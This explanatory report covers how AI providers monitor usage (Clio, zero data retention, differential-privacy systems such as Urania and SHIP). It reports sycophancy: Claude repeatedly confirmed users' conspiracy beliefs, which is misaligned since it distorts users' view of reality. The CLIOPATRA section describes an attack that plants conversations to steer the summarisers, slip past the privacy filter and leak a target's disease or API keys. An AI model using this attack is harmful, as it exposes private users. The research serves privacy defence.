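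An outsider would want to check both whether the monitoring protects privacy and whether it catches anything, but neither company's announcement gives a recall or false positive rate. With the provider's permission, a customer could measure recall by spreading a planted attack over several sessions and waiting for an alert. If many customers ran the same test and pooled their results, their estimate would not depend on the company selling the system.

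### The positions and the money behind them

Anthropic has argued since June that catching the most sophisticated attacks requires stored text. By November, it had changed who stores the text and who reads it after an alert. OpenAI presented its system as a way to preserve ZDR, but that system also analyses stored text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared the August versions in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's division of labour. Gogia considered the approach feasible and expected verification to be the hard part.

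Regulated companies told Anthropic that they understood the need for monitoring but could not easily let another vendor store their data, because they would have to notify customers and change contracts. They also wanted their own staff to review flagged text, since laws and professional rules restrict who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said that EFS gave the bank what it had asked for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) quoted Zach Powers of Abridge, a healthcare company, praising OpenAI's willingness to listen.

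These endorsements are good evidence of what large customers want, but weaker evidence that the systems work, because the customers helped design them and Wells Fargo spoke before the public beta. Help Net Security also describes the more than 100 companies Anthropic consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had a financial reason to make their monitoring sound as private as possible. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, and it opened the EFS beta days after going public. OpenAI was preparing for its own stock market listing when it previewed Private Safety Processing, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic's June rule is some evidence that its safety concern was real, because the company adopted the rule expecting to lose customers. Large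 enterprises got the rule changed, but PYMNTS reported in September that the old rule would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers using Mythos-class models.

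## Summarising usage across many conversations with Clio

Even if a provider stores conversations, people send models millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, and a classifier finds only the harms its developers had in mind. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see each group's description and size. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Google Trends, which gives an overall picture of what people search for.

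### One conversation's path through Clio

In an invented example, a nurse called Marta Keller uses her own Claude account to ask how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms. She mentions the child's name and the village clinic where she works. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the correct dose is 210 milligrams, but Claude answers 2,100 milligrams.

Clio begins with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns an election. Suppose they want a general picture, and the sample includes Keller's conversation.

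The next step extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A simple program can count the turns. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, extracts other facets by answering questions such as what the user asked for, which language they used, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. For open-ended questions, it is instructed to write at most two sentences and leave out names and other proper nouns. For Keller's conversation, it might write that the user asked how to calculate a child's medicine dose from body weight. This summary would leave out the names of the child and the clinic. It would also leave out the mistake, because the model was asked only what the user wanted, not whether the answer was right.

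Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers, and groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres:

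Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary *i*, and mᵢ is the centre of the group it belongs to.

K-means probably groups Keller's summary with other questions about doses. It has no category for leftovers, so it also puts a conversation unlike any other into the nearest group. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of *k* secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming its own group.

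To name a group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words, such as "Calculate medicine doses for children". A detail found in one in a thousand of the group's summaries has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the random sample.

A large sample produces thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40 similar groups, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every group to one of them, and renames each category to fit its contents. Clio repeats this until there are few enough categories to browse. With *L* levels, each level has this fraction of the number of groups in the level below:

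(n_top / n_base)^(1 / (L − 1))

With three levels, for example, 1,000 groups become 100 and then 10.

Two filters limit what analysts can see. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. If the minimum were 20 accounts, 500 questions from one clinic's shared account would not appear as a group. A model then reads the groups' names and descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private details, because even a large group's description could identify a company.

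Keller's conversation is now recorded only as part of a count. The analyst might see that 140 conversations were about children's doses and that a fifth of them were in German, but not that Claude gave a dangerous answer. If Claude made such a mistake in one in 50,000 conversations, a sample of a million would contain about 20 cases, probably scattered over several groups. An analyst who suspected the problem could add a facet for whether the user had corrected Claude, but this would find Keller's conversation only if Keller had noticed the error. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

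### Accuracy, privacy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps by hand. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half from those Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The summaries were accurate for 93 percent of the random conversations and 98 percent of the flagged ones. Most errors occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some requests. In a separate check of 5,904 group assignments, about 3 percent of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

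To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio grouped these without being given the topics, then assigned each group to the topic that fitted best. It put 94 percent of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 percent. They think this was partly because Claude was evasive when writing and summarising the conversations, and partly because some of the 18 harmful topics overlapped.

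These results suggest that Clio is good at measuring what people broadly use a model for. They are weaker evidence that it can find misuse, because each topic in the first set made up about 5 percent of the data, and a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 is 500 times rarer.

Accuracy varied little between languages, from 95.4 percent in English to 92.7 percent in Georgian. The breakdown by language covers only the ordinary topics, so Clio may do worse on harmful conversations in some languages.

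A model graded the privacy of text from 5,000 real conversations on a five-point scale, where 1 meant the text could identify an individual and 2 meant it could identify a small organisation or community. About 10 percent of the raw conversations received a 1 or 2, as did about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 deliberately difficult test examples. The 1.5 percent figure for summaries is rough because it is about as large as the model's error rate on those examples.

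The scale measures whether text identifies someone, not how sensitive it is. A description of severe suicidal thoughts gets the best grade if nobody could tell whose they are. Tamkin and colleagues rely on such tests because formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-text descriptions.

Clio is cheap to run, with an estimated cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. Extracting the facets accounted for $45 of this, because it is the only step that reads every conversation. The estimate assumes conversations average 1,000 tokens. The same number of agent transcripts, at 100,000 tokens each, would cost about $2,500.

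### Finding coordinated abuse

Clio can reveal abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to influence search engines. Many of the accounts had asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a conspicuously large group. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together, and removed them.

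Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. In the other, several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

All three abusers were sending a lot of similar traffic. A group that split one break-in into different technical questions would be harder to find this way, because its requests would fall into different clusters of ordinary questions. The cases show that Clio can find coordinated abuse, but not what share of it Clio finds. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how much coordinated abuse Anthropic later discovered by other means, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless.

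### Watching launches and elections

When a company releases a new capability, it may not know which harms to train a classifier for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's desktop. It used Claude to find conversations that used this capability and ran Clio on a large sample of them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and take action against some accounts.

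Before the US general election that year, a small model selected conversations that related even loosely to American politics or voting. Most of the groups Tamkin and colleagues describe were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff investigated other groups by running Clio again and, in some cases, reading conversations. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

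In both examples, nobody needed to know the exact form of misuse beforehand, but someone had to choose the subject to look into. They could do so after the conversations had taken place, because the conversations were still available to search.

### Finding classifiers' mistakes

Clio can also help a provider improve its inline classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score for each group of conversations with the share that the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were the useful ones for improving the classifiers.

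Some groups had low concern scores but many flags. Job seekers' requests for résumé help triggered false alarms, possibly because résumés contain many personal details. Programming questions about security and networking also triggered them, as did combat statistics for the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Other groups had high concern scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

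That 31 percent is not the classifiers' recall, because some of the conversations in the group may have been acceptable. Claude's concern scores can also be wrong, though they matched human ratings fairly well on 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Developers can best use the comparison to decide which kinds of conversation to examine. A provider that keeps only verdict records might see that a classifier raises a thousand alarms a day, but it could not tell that many of them come from conversations about fantasy characters.

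### When Anthropic can trace a result to an account

Anthropic runs a research version and a safety version of Clio, and the privacy protections described above apply mainly to the research version. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link results from the safety version to individual accounts.

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
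| Minimum group size | Yes | No |
| Final check for private details | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) customers in the 2024 paper | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic leaves out the minimum number of accounts per group and the final check so that it can find and act against accounts that break its rules. The minimum would hide an abuser who has only one account, and the final check would remove any group whose description pointed to a particular person or company. When a group's description suggests that users are breaking the rules, authorised staff can identify the accounts behind it and read flagged conversations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not use Clio's output to ban anyone automatically. This protects innocent users, because a group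 with an alarming name can contain harmless conversations.

The finding that no group description contained private information therefore does not apply to safety runs. A customer told that a provider uses "privacy-preserving" analysis should ask which version the provider means. Safety runs still limit how much staff need to read, because staff can start from suspicious groups and leave most other conversations unopened.

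### Looking for rarer patterns

Anthropic has since used Clio and similar methods to study specific risks. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) looked at emotional uses of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined what agents do and how closely people supervise them. The table gives the rarest pattern for which each study published a rate, and its last column is calculated from those rates.

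| Study | Main sample | Rarest pattern | Cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional use | 4,459,238 conversations | Romantic or sexual role-play, under 0.1% | Fewer than 4,500 |
| Loss of user autonomy | 1.5 million conversations | Signs that users had acted against their own values on the AI's guidance, 0.018% | About 270 |
| Agent autonomy | 998,481 actions by agents | Irreversible actions, 0.8% | About 8,000 |

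Clio would probably miss a pattern that occurs in 270 of 1.5 million conversations if it grouped them all by topic. The first two studies avoided this by deciding what to look for and having a model check each conversation for it before grouping the matches. This approach can find much rarer patterns, but it is less able to find harms that nobody had thought of.

In the study of user autonomy, Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several measures, using a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which applied to 0.076 percent of conversations. In one group of these conversations, Claude had repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring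 against them.

The 0.018 percent in the table comes from conversations in which users showed signs such as regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned to write things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues say their estimates of actual harm are likely a lower bound, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot. The first filter also missed just over 10 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

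False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If Opus wrongly found such signs in just one conversation in 10,000, that would account for 150 of the 270 cases. The published confidence interval, 0.016 to 0.021 percent, covers only sampling error. The validation is too coarse to show how many of the 270 cases are false alarms. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard counts a rating as correct even if the model calls a "moderate" conversation "severe".

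The study of emotional use found that 2.9 percent of conversations, or 131,484, involved needs such as personal advice, counselling or companionship. Romantic and sexual role-play was so rare that Anthropic left it out of the rest of the analysis. To test the labels without reading private chats, reviewers used 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. They agreed with Claude on the conversation type 84.3 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025).

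Anthropic did not follow individual users over time, which made emotional dependence hard to study. The sample covered 13 days and averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in each emotional category. Someone who talked to Claude every night might appear only once and look the same as someone who had a single bad evening. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar limit because privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts. Sampling each user's whole history could reveal dependence but would expose much more about each person.

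Anthropic could not reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same agent run, so it studied single actions, called tool calls, such as running code or sending an email. It had Claude score the risk of each from 1 to 10. One of the riskiest groups, which involved building hidden ways to steal API keys, averaged 6.0. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests, but it could not inspect the underlying data to check. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered had taken place.

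The same study used 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole piece of work because it makes the product. The study excluded groups of API actions with too few customers or tool calls, so it would miss a dangerous use confined to two or three companies. Anthropic continues to use this kind of analysis for other purposes, including a study of how people without coding experience direct an agent, which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

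### What Clio could do without stored conversations

Clio analyses stored conversations, and under strict zero data retention (ZDR) there are none. A provider could instead extract the facets, including a summary, while each request is still in memory, then store them and discard the text. It could group the summaries later in the usual way.

Suppose Keller's question now comes through her hospital's software under ZDR. The provider stores a sentence about calculating a child's dose and deletes everything else. If it learns in April that the model has been getting doses wrong since a March update, it can count how many people asked about doses in March. It can't find out how many got a wrong answer, because it didn't check for that before deleting the text. If it had kept the conversations, it could add a facet for wrong doses and run Clio again.

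The summaries are also text derived from the customer's prompts, so keeping them may break a promise to store no content. Some could identify a person or a small group: about 15,000 in a million summaries a day, at the 1.5 percent rate Tamkin and colleagues measured. That rate comes from consumer chats, and a hospital's letters contain more names to remove. Storing only the embeddings would not solve the problem, since an attacker can often reconstruct short texts from them.

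A stricter version could keep only facets with a fixed set of answers, such as a broad topic, the language and a concern score. This is close to a verdict record, but it also covers harmless traffic. It would show a sudden rise in questions about a known topic, but a new kind of misuse would go into the nearest existing category or into "other". The provider would therefore lose much of what makes Clio different from a classifier.

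ZDR also makes it hard to know when to summarise a conversation. Clio normally summarises a stored conversation once. A provider under ZDR receives the conversation again with each new turn and does not know which turn will be the last, so it would have to write a new summary each time and replace the old one. It could save money by summarising a random sample of requests, but some of those conversations would become harmful only after they had been summarised.

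Acting on the results would be harder too. In the search-engine case, staff could investigate the accounts once Clio had flagged them. With only summaries, a provider might see 40 accounts asking for keywords on one topic but be unable to read their conversations to check whether they were a spam network or 40 small shops in the same trade. The provider also couldn't repeat the check in which reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations, though it could test its summaries on synthetic text or on conversations that customers had agreed to share.

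Minimum group sizes cause a further problem with business traffic. If an update makes the model misread one hospital's letter format, the fault might affect 10,000 conversations, all from one account. A rule requiring each group to include several accounts would hide them. Without that rule, the provider would see a description of what one customer uses the model for, which the customer may have chosen ZDR to prevent.

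If the hospital keeps its own logs, it could avoid this by running the analysis itself. Tamkin and colleagues published Clio's main prompts, and running the analysis costs little. The hospital's staff could read the letters in a suspicious group and send the provider only a description of the fault. They would have a good chance of finding a problem with their own letters, but they couldn't see that twenty other hospitals had each noticed one odd answer.

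## Proving and testing the privacy of usage summaries

Clio's privacy protections depend largely on language models following instructions, such as leaving names out of a summary. Tamkin and colleagues found no private details in Clio's group descriptions, but nobody in their test tried to make the system leak any. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (March 2026, later revised) built a copy of Clio and attacked it.

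### An attack with planted conversations

The attacker in the study wants to know which disease a particular person has discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a mutual friend, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker can also open accounts, talk to the chatbot, and read Clio's group descriptions once the provider publishes them.

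Clio drops groups below a minimum size, so a single conversation should never get its own description. The attacker gets around this by planting conversations that resemble the target's and contain text meant to influence Clio's models. If Clio groups them with the target's conversation, they bring the group up to the minimum size and make its description more likely to mention the target's disease. A description that appears to summarize 50 conversations can then reveal private information about one person.

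Annamalai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 100 medical conversations based on synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases. They mixed each conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and attacked it separately. As a baseline, Sonnet 4.5 guessed each disease from the attacker's prior knowledge alone and got 22 percent right. The table shows the results for copies of Clio built on four families of models.

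| Models in the copy of Clio | Target grouped with planted conversations | Disease correct, using a word search | Disease correct, using a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |

The Claude row is the most relevant to Anthropic, which designed Clio's prompts for its own models. These success rates include lucky guesses, because the attacker used the baseline guess when the word search found nothing. In a stricter version, the attacker answered only after finding a disease in a matching description. With the Claude models, the attacker answered for 17 of the 100 conversations and was correct for all 17. For those people, the leak is worse than a 39 percent success rate suggests, because the attacker knows the answer is reliable.

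Clio's last safeguard is a model that grades each description for privacy. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave the best possible grade to more than half. Its stated rationale was that age, gender and a common disease do not identify anyone, which is true for most readers but not for someone who already knows a 47-year-old man with those symptoms.

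The researchers also planted conversations to steal API keys from 100 invented programming requests, and obtained 56 keys. Those requests asked the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to remain in the first summary.

### How closely the copy matches Anthropic's system

The copy used Clio's published prompts and the same small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to summarise conversations. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the group descriptions because Anthropic had withdrawn the older Sonnet model. Other differences made the attack easier than it would be in practice.

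The attack's success depends most on the size of the dataset, because a planted conversation is less likely to be grouped with its target when there are many other groups. In a further test with the Claude models, the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when certain. The attack succeeded on 26 percent of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8 percent in one of 10,000 and 2 percent in one of 100,000. Anthropic has run Clio on larger samples, of a million conversations or more.

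The target's conversation was also always in the dataset. If a provider analyses a random 1 percent of its traffic, the target's conversation has a 1 percent chance of inclusion, and the attacker has to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts per group, while the copy's published algorithm counts only conversations. The attacker might therefore need dozens of accounts against Anthropic's system.

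An attacker who doesn't know the minimum group size can plant extra conversations to make sure a group exceeds it, but the model that writes the description reads only a sample of each group. With 1,000 planted conversations and a sample of 50, the model has about a 5 percent chance of reading the target conversation. Outsiders also learn nothing from Clio's safety runs, because only authorised staff see the results.

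Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. In August 2026, however, Anthropic opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers and published group descriptions from the pilot. Anthropic reported that outside testers had failed to reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not cover attacks in which an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, plants conversations before a study. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions.

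Kairouz works at Google Research and helped develop the Google alternatives described below, so the criticism comes partly from a competitor. But anyone can check the central finding, that planted conversations can defeat all of Clio's filters at once. The study doesn't show how many real users are at risk. The results for larger datasets suggest that the share is small, but a low average risk doesn't protect someone whose former partner has targeted them.

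Annamalai and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but have not tried them. OpenAI's system should be harder to exploit because its classifiers assign conversations to fixed labels instead of writing free text. It publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, though an attacker could create 99 fake users to reach that minimum.

### What differential privacy guarantees

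Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a provider publishes. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A random procedure M turns a dataset into a report. The procedure satisfies DP if, for every set E of possible reports:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The same must hold with x and x′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit, and is often less than one in a million.

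Suppose the record is the conversation of Marta Keller, the nurse in the invented Clio example, and that without it the provider's report would have a 10 percent chance of mentioning overdoses in children. If δ is negligible, including her conversation can raise this chance to at most 27 percent with ε = 1, or 11 percent with ε = 0.1. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula offers no useful protection.

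A provider can meet this requirement for a count by adding random noise to it. With Laplace noise, values become less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step of one away from zero. Keller's conversation changes the true count by one, so it changes the probability of publishing any particular number by at most the same factor. At ε = 1, the noise is between −2 and 2 about 93 percent of the time, so a count of 140 conversations about children's doses would remain almost as informative.

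Planted conversations don't weaken the guarantee, because the definition compares two datasets that both contain them. The guarantee also holds regardless of what an attacker already knows. Anything computed from a DP report remains private as long as the computation doesn't use the original conversations again, so a language model can safely rewrite a table of noisy counts. But each new report on the same conversations weakens the guarantee, so two reports with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 2.

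The guarantee applies to a chosen unit, such as one conversation or everything from one user. If the unit is a conversation with ε = 1 and Keller has had 20 conversations, her overall limit is ε = 20, which is no protection in practice. A customer should therefore ask for the unit as well as ε.

Even a small ε doesn't hide what many records have in common. If 500 employees mention the same secret project, a DP report can include its name, because removing any one conversation would hardly change the result. DP also doesn't restrict who can read the original text, so a provider's staff could read every conversation even if the published report satisfies DP.

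### Urania's private summaries

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to a system like Clio. As in Clio, a language model first summarises each conversation, and software then turns the summary into an embedding. The published prompt instructs the model to ignore conversations that aren't in English.

Urania then groups the embeddings with a private version of k-means. Ordinary k-means might place a group's centre next to one unusual conversation, which would reveal that the conversation exists. The private version adds noise and outputs only the centres, not which conversations belong to them. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold.

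For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the conversation summaries and chooses up to five keywords for each summary from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs in the group, adds noise to the counts, and selects the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The five-keyword limit caps how much any one conversation can affect the counts.

The keyword list could leak a name or a diagnosis, so Liu and colleagues either take the keywords from public data or use a differentially private method that admits only words found in enough conversations. A language model then writes the group's name and description from the selected keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries, so an instruction planted in a conversation can at most influence the choice of keywords.

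Noise can also push an empty group over the threshold. Urania gives such a group random keywords, so a description may occasionally refer to conversations that never took place.

The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list, if that list comes from private data. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the total ε for each setting, the share of topics in a non-private version's summaries that Urania recovered, and how often a language model chose Urania's summary over the non-private one.

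| Total ε | Topics recovered | Urania's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No limit | 91% | Not reported |

At ε = 17, the summaries cover most topics, but the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless because e^17 is about 24 million. Lowering ε to 5 still leaves a factor of 148 and removes more than nine-tenths of the topics. Most of this loss comes from the private clustering. It produced about 3,700 groups at the loosest setting and only 300 at the strictest, because noise moved many cluster centres to places with no conversations nearby.

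The language model's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. In a separate test, the model scored both kinds of summary below 1.4 out of 5 on average. It may also favour broad descriptions because they are hard to call wrong. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private version titled the conversation "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An analyst looking for a new kind of misuse would learn little from a title as vague as Urania's.

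### Testing whether Urania leaks

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect a single conversation in Urania's output. They created one sensitive conversation about health and 99 ordinary ones. They then ran the system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. For each run, they measured how closely any summary resembled the sensitive conversation.

The result is an AUC, the chance that a random run with the sensitive conversation scores higher than a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Urania scored 0.53 and the non-private version 0.58. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.05, so the test does not clearly show that Urania leaks less. The test used ε = 21, at which the formal privacy guarantee is very weak.

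The test was also too weak to show what a determined attacker could learn. It detected only a slight leak in a system like Clio, while Annamalai and colleagues extracted diseases from their copy of Clio with near certainty. They ran the same attack on Urania, using the list of possible diseases as its keywords to create a worst case. When Urania was built on Claude, the attacker's claims to have found a disease were correct 48 percent of the time at ε = 25 and 65 percent at ε = 50, compared with 100 percent against Clio.

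Urania's noise therefore helped even at values of ε so large that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. One reason is that noise can put an unrelated disease in a group's description, which makes the attacker's answer less reliable. But an answer that is right two times out of three is still a serious leak. A better attack might do more damage, and only a small ε gives protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

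### A strict guarantee on millions of conversations

The noise needed for a small ε distorts results less in larger datasets, because the counts grow while the noise stays the same. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, so removing any one conversation changes the probability of any result by no more than about 4 percent.

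None of the researchers looked at users' images or individual prompts. Urania produced about 800 groups in five areas, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw the percentages for each group. In social and viral groups, nearly 80 percent of conversations asked for people in the image. The noise prevented precise comparisons of prompt length or complexity across the five areas.

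This ε is 125 times smaller than the strictest setting in the Urania paper, probably in large part because Tucker-Ray and colleagues took a random sample of Gemini's traffic. Sampling strengthens DP because nobody outside knows whether a given conversation was included. If a procedure has a guarantee of ε and includes each conversation with probability q, the new guarantee is:

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

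For example, sampling one conversation in 10,000 reduces an ε of 5 to about 0.015. It also reduces a safety team's coverage, because the sample leaves out most rare events. A kind of misuse that occurs in 5,000 conversations would probably not appear in the sample.

The guarantee covers only what a single conversation adds, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues claim too much when they say it makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data in its summaries. A user with 100 conversations in the dataset has a limit of ε = 4, and information shared by hundreds of users could still appear. As a further precaution, the researchers excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

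The study shows that a method using differential privacy can produce a useful description of popular activities. The topics it covered were marketing, education, shopping, architecture and social media trends, so it doesn't test whether the method can find abuse.

### Fixed concepts and questions chosen in advance

Urania forms new groups each time it runs, so a group from March may have no counterpart in April. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, proposes measuring a fixed list of concepts instead. The system gives each conversation a total weight of at most one, which it can divide among several concepts. It then sums the weights for each concept, adds noise, and releases the concepts with the highest totals.

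This design can protect a whole user. The system first adds up the weights from all of a user's conversations, then scales the total down if it exceeds a limit, B:

V = B · U / max(B, ‖U‖)

Here *U* is the user's list of total weights, ‖U‖ is the sum of those weights and *V* is the scaled list. If B is 5, someone with 200 conversations counts no more than someone with five. The noise must grow in proportion to B, so a higher limit represents heavy users better but makes rare concepts harder to detect.

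A language model then writes the report from the released concepts and numbers, and a separate program rejects claims that those concepts and numbers don't support. The check is needed because differential privacy doesn't make a report accurate. The report would still be private if the model wrote that questions about drug doses had doubled when the noisy counts showed a fall.

A fixed list makes results comparable from month to month but misses anything new. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep some of Urania's ability to discover new categories. Analysts first write the questions they want to answer, such as which symptoms users mention and which tests doctors recommend for them. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them. SHIP then builds categories for each attribute from the private conversations and adds plausible ones from a language model's general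 knowledge.

SHIP releases an artificial table that roughly preserves the relationships between the attributes, but whose rows don't correspond to real conversations. Chen and colleagues had a model answer questions using the output of several systems. On WildChat with ε = 1, it answered 63 percent correctly using SHIP, 45 percent using the best alternative and 6 percent using Urania.

The comparison favours SHIP because it is designed to answer a known set of questions, while Urania is designed for open-ended exploration. SHIP's categories also have the same three-level structure as the reference answers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative result is that SHIP's accuracy on WildChat did not improve with weaker privacy. It was 53 percent at ε = 5 and 59 percent at ε = 10, so noise was apparently not the main source of error in those tests.

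Noise can still hide rare categories. SHIP splits its privacy budget among all attributes and levels, so a table with four attributes and three levels needs about 3.5 times as much noise at each step as a single list. The language model can add hidden categories back, but only those it can generate itself. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, even at ε = 10, because few conversations follow exactly the same sequence.

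### Proving that the provider followed the procedure

A provider could promise ε = 1 and still read the conversations or secretly use a larger ε. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that lets outsiders check such promises. The system processes uploads inside trusted execution environments, which hide the data even from Google.

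A user's phone encrypts each upload and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it and the required values of ε and δ. A key service, itself running on trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the source code, and the phone uploads data only if the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. Google therefore can't secretly give one user a weaker policy than everyone else.

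Google uses the system in production. In one application, a small Gemma model sorts transcripts from the company's Recorder app into topics, and Google sees only a noisy count for each topic. The model starts fresh for each upload, so one person's text can't affect how it handles another's.

The policy fixes the privacy limits but not the exact question. An analyst could therefore ask about wrong drug doses after the uploads have arrived, as long as the policy still allows another use of the data. This would restore some of the flexibility a provider loses by discarding text, but the encrypted text must stay in storage until the analyst asks. The key service deletes the keys after a set time, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on schedule.

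Each upload counts as a separate unit, so someone whose phone uploads every day has much weaker protection over a month than the stated ε suggests. Cheu and colleagues plan to let customers choose a larger unit, such as all of a user's data from one week. Their system also doesn't yet prevent leaks through the length of encrypted messages or through a program's running time or pattern of memory use.

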